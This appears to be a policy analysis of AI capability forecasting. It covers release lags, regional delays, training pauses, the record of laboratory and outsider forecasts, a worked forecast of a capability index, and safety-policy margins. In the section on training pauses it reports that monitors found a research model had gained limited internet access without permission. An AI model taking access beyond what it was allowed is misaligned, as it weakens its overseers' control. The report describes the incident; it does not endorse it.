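A company can also lose permission to sell a model that is already out. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable and the restricted Mythos. Anthropic was selling a newer version, Fable 5.1, by September.

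The relation between internal and commercial models doesn't cover withdrawals after release, because the release lag ends on the first day of sale. To forecast what customers can buy on a given date, a forecaster also has to estimate the chance that a released model will still be available. For a buyer planning around a single supplier, that risk may matter more than a one-month error in the estimated lag.

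Customers outside the United States sometimes wait longer. GovAI examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |

The study counts 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data, and it affected image, audio and video features more than text. Another nine had causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The attributions rest on public sources, and the study has not been formally peer-reviewed.

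A forecast of the best model on sale in Europe needs only a small correction for regional delays. No model that led the public capability index reached the UK late. In the EU, the only delay was for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which arrived 71 days late, though developers there could use the model through its API from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, no general release was late in either market.

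That record may not hold. The EU could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, after the study's data end. The study also suggests that American national security policy may now limit European access more than European regulation does. Past delays are little help in estimating that risk, because most had other causes.

### Pauses in training

A pause in training lowers the forecast of what a laboratory's internal models can do, but does not lengthen the expected lag between an internal model and its release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety work. A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors found that a research model had gained limited internet access without permission.

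At the recent rate, eleven days of lost progress amount to only 0.4 points on the public index. But OpenAI stopped evaluating its most capable models as well as training them, which can also delay a finished model that is waiting for its safety tests. In that case, the same pause lowers I and lengthens L. The company acknowledged a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

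Anthropic's delay is longer. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) set out its plans on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the delay would give the company time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision.

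Anthropic has delayed training its next AI model by six weeks, which corresponds to about 1.6 points. It may extend the delay in January if it is not satisfied, and smaller research projects continue in the meantime, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The products of early 2027 will probably come from models that already exist, so the delay should most affect later products, which are closer to the period covered by a forecast made now for 12 to 18 months ahead.

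Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, the company did mention a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but outsiders still can't measure its length.

Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. The company finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 roughly four to six weeks apart. If each had been a large enough advance to require a 60-day wait, the newest one or two would have been kept out of that research at any time. Older models and human researchers would continue the research, so progress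 would slow by less than the length of the wait suggests.

### Releases up to December 2026

Anthropic has also put off the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Unlike the pretraining delay, this delay adds directly to the release lag, and it has no published end date. Like D in the invented example, these models count as waiting, and their final lag is unknown.

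*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safe to release, and that some thought the problem was fixable while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Neither company announced a general halt.

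The report is good evidence that the debate exists, but a poor guide to its outcome, because the sources are unnamed, worried employees have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a journalist, and executives make the decision. The report should still raise a forecaster's estimate of the share of models that never ship, though by how much is a matter of judgement.

OpenAI's new requirements, published on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, are more concrete and cover three stages: research, use by employees and release to outside users. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests, examines alerts from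 internal use and has outside parties test its most capable models.

OpenAI says that the demand for stronger evidence slows its releases. That demand may not lengthen L, the lag from first internal use to release, because the first review comes before internal use. Suppose a model used to enter internal use one month after training and go on sale three months later. If the new review adds a month before internal use and nothing afterwards, customers wait five months from the end of training instead of four, but a forecaster who tracks only L still measures three.

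Reviews may begin even earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Delays at that point would not be detectable from a model's release date.

So far, companies have kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later. On 23 November, OpenAI began offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weaker source than a company announcement, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

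These releases don't refute the worried employees, who were talking about stronger models that remain internal. But they show that a company can withhold its best model and still sell a better product than it had in the summer. The gap between the best internal model and the best commercial one will probably grow, even as new products keep coming out.

Competition limits how long one company's caution can keep a better model off the market. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic alone holds a model back, a rival will probably offer something similar within a few months. Suppose three companies each have a 30% chance of withholding their best model. If they decide independently, the chance that all three withhold is 0.3³, or 2.7%. A common cause, such as a new law or a danger that all their models share, could raise that chance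 to as much as 30%.

According to Mills, some people see a middle course in which companies keep their strongest models internal and outsiders benefit through products for enterprise work, science or mathematics. Customers could then buy a model's results even though the model itself would never be released. A forecaster would have to predict which services the company will offer and how much of the model's ability each one will deliver.

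## How forecasts by laboratories and outsiders turned out

Laboratory employees' public forecasts for 2025 and 2026 don't show that they predict better than outsiders, even though they know which models their laboratory has, how much computing power it expects and what it plans to sell. Some of their forecasts failed badly and others came true, though the best-known of these was judged a success by OpenAI itself. Outsiders, using public information, predicted several 2025 benchmark scores quite closely.

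Forecasts by laboratories and outsiders can only be compared roughly because the two groups rarely forecast the same thing. Outsiders tend to forecast scores on named benchmarks, while insiders tend to describe future AI capabilities without specifying how to test them.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track for an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The AI researcher would handle entire research projects on its own (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

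On 6 September 2026, a little over ten months later, OpenAI declared that it had met the first target. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it says it reached the goal "according to our measurements" and defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

That definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that usually failed could still meet it. In the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Even in OpenAI's November figures, agents completed only 35% of tasks of that length without help.

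The target may also have become easier. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) described the promised system as one that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. OpenAI's September definition requires neither. This account is second-hand, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI changed the definition, but it shows how differently people could understand the target.

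AI Productivity also cites an MIT Technology Review report that OpenAI had refocused all its research on this goal. The October statement was therefore a plan as much as a prediction. Meeting it is better evidence that OpenAI can reach a goal it works towards than that it can predict progress it doesn't control.

OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after it declared the first target met. The new target would be a better test if an outside body decided beforehand what would count as meeting it.

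### The share of code written by AI

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

He didn't specify whose code. If he meant the whole industry, he was far too optimistic. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft and Salesforce had said AI wrote about 30% of their code, and that a study in *Science* had found AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub. Six months after the forecast, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade it, and the chatbot gave it an F.

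A more generous reading is that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, judged the forecast on that basis seven months after he made it and still found it probably false. Amodei had just said that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when his interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he qualified this to "on many teams".

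Anthropic later gave its own figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The published estimates do not form a consistent series:

| Date | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | low single digits | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei |
| October 2025 | about 50% of merged code | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70% to 90% | Anthropic spokesperson |
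| January 2026 | "pretty much 100%" | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code |
| May 2026 | more than 80% of merged code | Anthropic |

Merged code is code that engineers have added to the company's shared codebase. Redwood Research thought the share would be closer to 90% than 50% if it included every useful script, even those staff ran only once. Whether the forecast failed could therefore depend on which definition is used.

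If the share of merged code was still below 90% in May 2026, Amodei's forecast was at least eight months too early. He was right, though, that the share would rise very fast. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written 12 months after the forecast, was fairly favorable, although the blogger had expected to laugh at the forecast.

The Redwood post also compares Amodei's forecast with its author's own. It interprets Amodei as giving a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and estimates that the author's forecast would have beaten his by a little over one bit. A one-bit lead means giving twice as much probability to what happened. On the yes-or-no question, Amodei gave a 35% chance of a miss, so an outsider one bit ahead would have given 70%. However, the author was partly judging their own forecast, had not published a probability beforehand, and had some inside information from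 private conversations with Anthropic employees.

### Vague forecasts and failed ones

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". For 2027, he said only that robots able to do real-world tasks "may" arrive. *Thanks For the Memos*, a commentary on the essay, called this bold but noted that much depended on what those words meant.

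Altman's 2026 forecast probably came true. A mathematician produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, which would count as a novel insight on most readings, and Altman hadn't limited his forecast to OpenAI's models. Without an agreed test, though, a sceptic could credit the insight to the mathematician.

Some forecasts were specific enough to be judged wrong. In 2024, Elon Musk of xAI wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual collection of forecasts with gradings, grades this as mostly false.

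In the same collection, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. His score was 0.6², or 0.36, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so he had the wrong company and was less than a year early. The collection doesn't list employers, so he may not have been an insider when he wrote this.

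Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. He was right by METR's measurement, which put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, but wrong by OpenAI's records, in which the company's agents completed only 13% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided in March.

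An outsider could have made his forecast. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. If that horizon doubles every 131 to 207 days, it reaches 7 to 13 hours by July 2026.

Two other insider forecasts are still open or hard to check. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg guessed that AI would write most of the code for Meta's coding-agent projects within 12 to 18 months. Only Meta can confirm the result. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That looks optimistic, because AI still mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers when METR reviewed the company's July models.

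The collection found that most graded forecasts had overestimated progress, but it notes a selection effect, because people who expect little to happen in the next year seldom publish forecasts. Sceptics who do publish can score well, as Gary Marcus did when he predicted that no system would solve more than 4 of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

### A three-month forecast by Anthropic's staff

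These were all public statements, but one internal forecast has also come out because Anthropic used it as safety evidence. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether they thought there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6, with better tools and surrounding software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company reported that none of them did.

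The forecast was apparently correct, since METR knew of no credible reports that the model had later automated a high-risk field. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey is a weak test of the staff's judgement.

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 49% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%, although their Brier scores would be 0.24 and 0.0001 if the event did not happen. A company trying to rule out a danger needs to know whether its staff think the chance is 49% or 1%.

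The agreement also came only after Anthropic followed up with five of the 16, who had first chosen other answers. Anthropic concluded that these five had been considering a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it had only summaries of them, and Anthropic had contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk.

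The survey's wording also biased answers in the same direction. Staff first read that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and letting respondents give any percentage.

In February, Anthropic's best estimate in the same risk report, held with low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. By April, with Claude Mythos Preview, the company had concluded that its progress had sped up. The February estimate was about past progress, but a forecast of the next model based on it would have been too low by about five months of progress.

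### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* is the outside forecast with the most detailed published grading. It is a scenario written partly to be vivid, but it was close to what its authors believed. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

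AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. That figure weights each category of prediction equally, and weighting each prediction equally instead raises the mean to 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, a 15-month forecast would be about five months of progress too far ahead.

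Individual predictions did much better or worse than that:

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue of $18 billion | about $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead, by the authors' estimate |

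The coding benchmark gained less than a fifth of the points the authors had predicted. Their grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which of two curves they use. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central version of their model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The authors disclosed this, but an outside judge might have counted only the published curve.

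They also judged that AI was speeding up research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. One of the graders later told a critic on Second Thoughts that the low grade was due more to this revision than to slow growth since then.

More recent evidence better supports the scenario, which had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's October estimate for Anthropic implies a speedup from AI of about 1.7 times, with a wide range. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, was probably too cautious. The authors raised their overall grade to between 70% and 90% later in 2026, after removing some older predictions from the comparison.

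The scenario's model also implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May, so it may not be possible to tell by then whether the prediction was right.

The forecasters' longer-range dates have changed more than their grades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had. Most of the change came from rebuilding the model, and less came from new evidence. A forecaster's dates can therefore change substantially without any surprising events.

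### What 421 people expected of 2025

A survey by AI Digest had a larger sample and a longer forecast period, about a year. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional who expects very powerful AI by 2040. The organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, so some respondents may have worked at laboratories.

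| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey's median forecast missed by 10 points on average. OpenAI's o3 demonstration raised two of the starting scores while the survey was open. A forecast of no further change from those higher scores would have missed by 30 points.

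Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecasts for January 2026 were very similar to the survey's, at 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench. Both methods were a little too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench. This suggests that the survey respondents' accuracy came mostly from the same public trends.

Respondents were less accurate about dangerous capabilities. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to tell much about forecasting skill. Epoch AI mentions another study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) also greatly underestimated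 how much AI could help with biology.

Epoch AI thinks that respondents' suspicion of the laboratories caused part of the error. Many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking tests because these would bring more scrutiny. Overcorrecting for insiders' incentives can therefore make a forecast worse.

### How much inside knowledge helps

The survey's revenue question gives a rough idea of how much private information helps forecasters. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old data for OpenAI. People inside the companies would have known the true starting figure, which Epoch AI puts at about $6.4 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic.

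Correcting the starting figure would have raised the forecast to about $19 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, or $22 billion if respondents had kept the same growth multiple. Most of the error would have remained, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone expected. Inside information about a model's current ability likewise corrects a forecast's starting point but not its growth rate.

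Insiders have some information about growth, such as results from small training runs and plans for computing power. This information should help most in predicting a future product's benchmark scores, but none of the public forecasts above gives such a score. Companies have good commercial reasons not to publish these predictions, so insiders may forecast better than their public statements suggest.

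The laboratories' incentives also vary with the occasion. OpenAI announced its research targets on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. Anthropic published its 80% figure for AI-written code while preparing to go public, as Nolan (2026) reports, though it also called for an industry-wide pause at the time, which is not a usual way to attract investors. In a safety assessment, a laboratory has the opposite incentive, to understate what its models can do. If Anthropic's staff had rated Opus 4.6 as a likely replacement for researchers, the company might have needed stricter safeguards.

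A forecaster should therefore expect public targets to be somewhat optimistic and safety assessments to understate what models can do. It is unclear how much to correct for this. Amodei's forecast for code was at least eight months too early according to the official figures, but OpenAI's research target needed no correction under the company's own definition.

Laboratories also control some of the outcomes that outsiders forecast. OpenAI sets its own risk ratings. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its list of risks, which left one of the survey's questions without an answer.

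### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, laboratories and outsiders would give probabilities for the same questions on the same day. The questions should be about products that customers will be able to use, such as the best score any of them will get on a named benchmark with specified software and a fixed budget. Someone outside the laboratories would have to judge the outcomes.

Redwood Research has asked Anthropic for similar forecasts 3 to 12 months ahead, covering which software tasks AI will do on its own and how much it will speed up engineers. It also wants Anthropic to publish its measurements in system cards. It trusts precise claims made there more than executives' remarks in interviews.

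A company that publishes a forecast in advance gives itself a target and may reveal its plans to competitors. Its employees could instead give sealed forecasts to an outside organisation, which would open them after the deadline. The company would then get much less publicity from optimistic forecasts, and would find it harder to direct its research towards the questions being forecast.

Forecasts from a third group would help to separate the effects of inside knowledge from those of incentives. The six METR employees with access to Anthropic's internal systems would be suitable because they gain nothing from its share price. If they forecast better than outsiders, their access is probably the reason. If they also forecast better than Anthropic's own staff, the staff's incentives or closeness to the work may be causing errors.

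The test would need many questions. If two groups are equally good, one of them will be closer on at least 8 out of 10 questions about 11% of the time. If insiders are closer on 60% of questions, it would take about 100 independent questions for their lead over an even split to reach twice its standard error. AI forecasts are far from independent, since a single new training method can raise scores on every benchmark at once, so the organisers would have to repeat the test over several years. The first results of 15-month forecasts made in December 2026 would come in March 2028, the month OpenAI's automated researcher is due.

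## Putting the parts into one forecast

One example is a forecast of the best commercial model's score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index on 3 December 2027, 15 months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167. The forecast depends on assumptions about the rate of progress, the release lag, the product shortfall and the chance that a company withholds the leading model.

### What cancels out

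When internal models improve at a steady rate, a constant release lag and product shortfall don't affect how fast products improve, so only changes in them matter here. With internal ability growing by r points a year, products gain over h years

gain = r·(h − ΔL) − ΔS

where ΔL is the change in the lag, in years, and ΔS is the change in the shortfall. If both are zero, the gain is r·h. At 14 points a year that is 14 × 1.25 = 17.5 points, and the forecast is 184.5.

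If longer safety reviews instead increase the lag from 4 months to 8, the products of December 2027 will come from models that entered internal use in April 2027 rather than August. This lowers the forecast by 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points, to 179.8.

Even if the lag between internal models and products is constant, its length determines which months of internal progress count toward the forecast. With a lag of four months, products improve between September 2026 and December 2027 by as much as internal models improve between May 2026 and August 2027. An acceleration that starts inside the laboratories in September 2027 would not reach products until January 2028, too late to affect this forecast.

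### What inside knowledge is worth

By September 2026, four of those 15 months of internal progress had already happened, and only laboratory staff had seen them. How much this improves their forecasts depends on why forecasts go wrong.

Suppose each month's progress differs from the expected amount by a random error that has nothing to do with the errors of other months. The forecast error then accumulates like a random walk, and its variance (the average squared error) grows in proportion to the number of months. Someone who has seen 4 of the 15 months has 11 left to predict:

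- The variance falls to 11/15 of its former value, a cut of 27%.
- The typical error falls to √(11/15), or 0.86 of its former value, a cut of about 14%.

The advantage is larger if the main uncertainty is the slope. An error in the slope shifts every month's forecast in the same direction, so the forecast error grows in proportion to time. If the true rate is 20 points a year instead of 14, an outsider will be 7.5 points too low after 15 months and an insider 5.5 points too low after 11. The insider's error is 27% smaller, and its variance is 46% smaller.

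Four months of internal scores are too few to estimate the slope well. With three record-setting models over 106 days, the formula used earlier to distinguish a jump from a new slope gives a standard error of 5.9 points a year, about as large as the difference between 14 and 20 points a year.

These figures are upper limits for the public frontier, because staff see only their own company's models and a rival may set the next record. Outsiders also get some inside information. A reader of a month-old risk report has seen three of the 15 months, which cuts the random-walk error by 11%. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published its base models' perplexity over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the training loss, so a loss of 2.41 corresponds to about 11.1. The published values give outsiders a record of pretraining, but not of the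 reinforcement learning behind much of the recent gain.

### The combined forecast

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 167 on 3 September 2026 | Epoch AI's score for Astra |
| Slow slope | 10 points a year, 25% chance | Rate from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
| Central slope | 14 points a year, 50% chance | Trend since September 2024 |
| Fast slope | 20 points a year, 25% chance | 1.4 times the trend, METR's estimate of the speedup across several laboratories |
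| Release lag | Constant | Simplification |
| Product shortfall | Constant | Simplification |
| Leading model withheld | 30% chance, costs 3 points | Judgement |
| Scatter around the line | Standard deviation of 2.4 points | Width of Epoch AI's prediction interval |

The probabilities assigned to the slopes are also judgements. The scatter comes from Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record-setting model, which was 8 points wide on the last date in its data. Besides errors in the scores and models' distance from the trend line, that interval includes a little uncertainty about the slope, so using it here counts some of the slope uncertainty twice.

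When the best model is withheld, customers lose only its lead over the second-best model. In the summer of 2026, withholding Claude Fable 5 would have lowered the best score available to customers by less than one point, because GPT-5.5 Pro was almost as good. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra shared first place in October, so withholding either one would not have lowered the best score. In November the leader was five points ahead. Three points is a rough middle value for the loss. The public trend already includes some withholding, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview, so the 30% has to be the chance of a restriction beyond what was usual in the past.

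The three slopes and two outcomes give six cases:

| Slope | Leading model on sale | Leading model withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 179.5 (17.5%) | 176.5 (7.5%) |
| 14 points a year | 184.5 (35%) | 181.5 (15%) |
| 20 points a year | 192.0 (17.5%) | 189.0 (7.5%) |

Adding the scatter to each case and combining the cases gives a median of about 184 and an 80% range of 178 to 192. Customers would then have a model 11 to 25 points better than Astra. For comparison, models improved by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra.

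Epoch AI's interval ends on 1 January 2027 at 166.2 to 176.4. Extending its edges at their latest rates gives about 178 to 192 for December 2027. The combined forecast gives the same range, but at 80% confidence instead of 90%, because it allows for the slope itself to change, while Epoch AI's interval assumes that the current line continues.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most:

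| Change | Effect on the central forecast of 184.5 |
|---|---|
| Slope of 20 instead of 14 | +7.5 |
| Slope of 10 instead of 14 | −5.0 |
| Lag grows from 4 to 8 months | −4.7 |
| Leading model withheld | −3.0 |
| Shortfall grows by 2 points a year | −2.5 |
| Start from Epoch AI's trend line (165.3) instead of Astra | −1.7 |

The slope is the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast. If a forecaster knew the slope would be 14, the 80% range would shrink from 14 points wide to 7. Knowing that nobody would withhold the leading model would shrink it by less than half a point.

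The result would be different if every company held back its best work at once, because no rival would fill the gap. That case is closer to the longer lag in the table than to the loss of one model. The range also leaves out the possibility that the whole industry speeds up by 1.9 times, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, in which case the forecast would be about 200.

### The first new record

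Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 67 days after Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) score it at 174 in *The Epoch Brief*. They list Astra at 169, up from 167, because Epoch AI had changed its statistical method and continues to update the index. Another edition put Astra at 166. The gap between the highest and lowest of Astra's three scores equals two and a half months of progress at the central slope, so forecasters have to specify which edition will be used to judge their forecast.

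Starting from 169, the central slope gives a forecast of 171.6 for 9 November, and the fast slope gives 172.7. Fable 5.2 scored higher than both forecasts. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contribution to research could be speeding up progress, but that this score is only one data point. The difference could equally be a jump, or partly an error in the score.

The record still changes the forecast, because adding Astra's two extra points moves the 80% range to 180 to 194. Going from 174 to only 180 by December 2027 would take 5.6 points a year, slightly slower than non-reasoning models improved before 2025, so the bottom of the range looks too low. Reaching 194 would take 18.8 points a year, which is less than the fast slope. If the whole surprise lasts and progress continues at the central rate, the forecast becomes 189.

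A customer who does one kind of work should start from the score for that field. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on mathematics alone, in the same edition that put it at 166 overall.

### When errors cost different amounts

The median is the right number to plan for only if forecasting too high and too low are equally costly. Suppose that each point of underestimation costs u and each point of overestimation costs v. Raising the planned level by one point saves u if the true score turns out higher and costs v if it turns out lower. It is worth continuing to raise the level until the chance that the true score falls below it equals

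u / (u + v)

If a safety team judges that being unprepared is nine times as bad as preparing too early, it should plan for the 90th percentile, which is 192 in the original forecast. At the central slope, products would not reach that level until June 2028, so the team would deliberately prepare about six months early.

A company that promises its customers a feature has the opposite problem. If promising too much is three times as bad as promising too little, the company should plan for the 25th percentile, about 180. In the central forecast, products reach that level in August 2027, which leaves the company a margin of nearly four months before December.

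### Margins in safety policies

Early safety policies applied this kind of caution to the timing of tests. They measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a method that achieves the same result with half the computing power counts as a doubling. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from tools and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

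These intervals limit how far ability can rise between tests, so the danger threshold used in a test must be at least that far below the real one. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods multiply its effect by three, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A fourfold increase then takes about six months, and a sixfold increase about eight.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to estimate how much each new method contributes. A rule based only on raw computing power would probably not have required a test of GPT-5, which seems to have used less than the weaker GPT-4.5. The time limits in both policies help cover such cases.

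Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic's risk reports assess the company's activities as a whole instead of one model. In the three to six months between reports, the public frontier rises by 3.5 to 7 points at the central slope and by 5 to 10 at the fast slope. A margin based on the average rate can be too small if a new model improves by more than usual. The step up to Mythos Preview was unusually large, so in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) Anthropic gave less weight to the argument that a new model would probably be safe because similar earlier ones had been.

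The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves the size of the safety margin to each developer. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers can schedule lighter tests by time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures. The margin must allow for improvements after a test, for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. A developer whose forecasts have often been too low should therefore keep a wider margin.

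### Estimating the next risk tier

Under the same chapter, developers have to forecast their models' capabilities. They first have to define measurable tiers of capability for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Under Measure 1.1, they then have to estimate when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" beyond the highest tier any of their existing models has reached, and give their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. The estimates can be time ranges or probability distributions, and can draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other developers.

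The words "have a model" matter because they don't mention sale. On a plain reading, a developer has to forecast its internal models. Suppose that a laboratory expects its next tier at a score of 180, its internal models are four months ahead of its products, and its best product scored 167 in September 2026:

| Slope | Products reach 180 | Internal models reach 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points a year | Late April 2027 | Late December 2026 |
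| 14 points a year | Early August 2027 | Early April 2027 |
| 10 points a year | Late December 2027 | Late August 2027 |

The laboratory could report a range of December 2026 to August 2027, with April 2027 as the central estimate. In practice it would use a test of the dangerous skill instead of a general index, since the index can rise while that skill stays the same.

A laboratory can reach a new tier some time before announcing it publicly. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, in which OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model met the threshold earlier.

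The European Code also requires developers to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, taking into account how they expect to develop and use models over the following 12 months. They must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, so the regulator sees the estimates even if they aren't published. METR's (2025) template for such a framework includes an estimate of when a developer may reach higher tiers.

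The Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways. A company that does so might not produce these estimates.

### Designing products for future models

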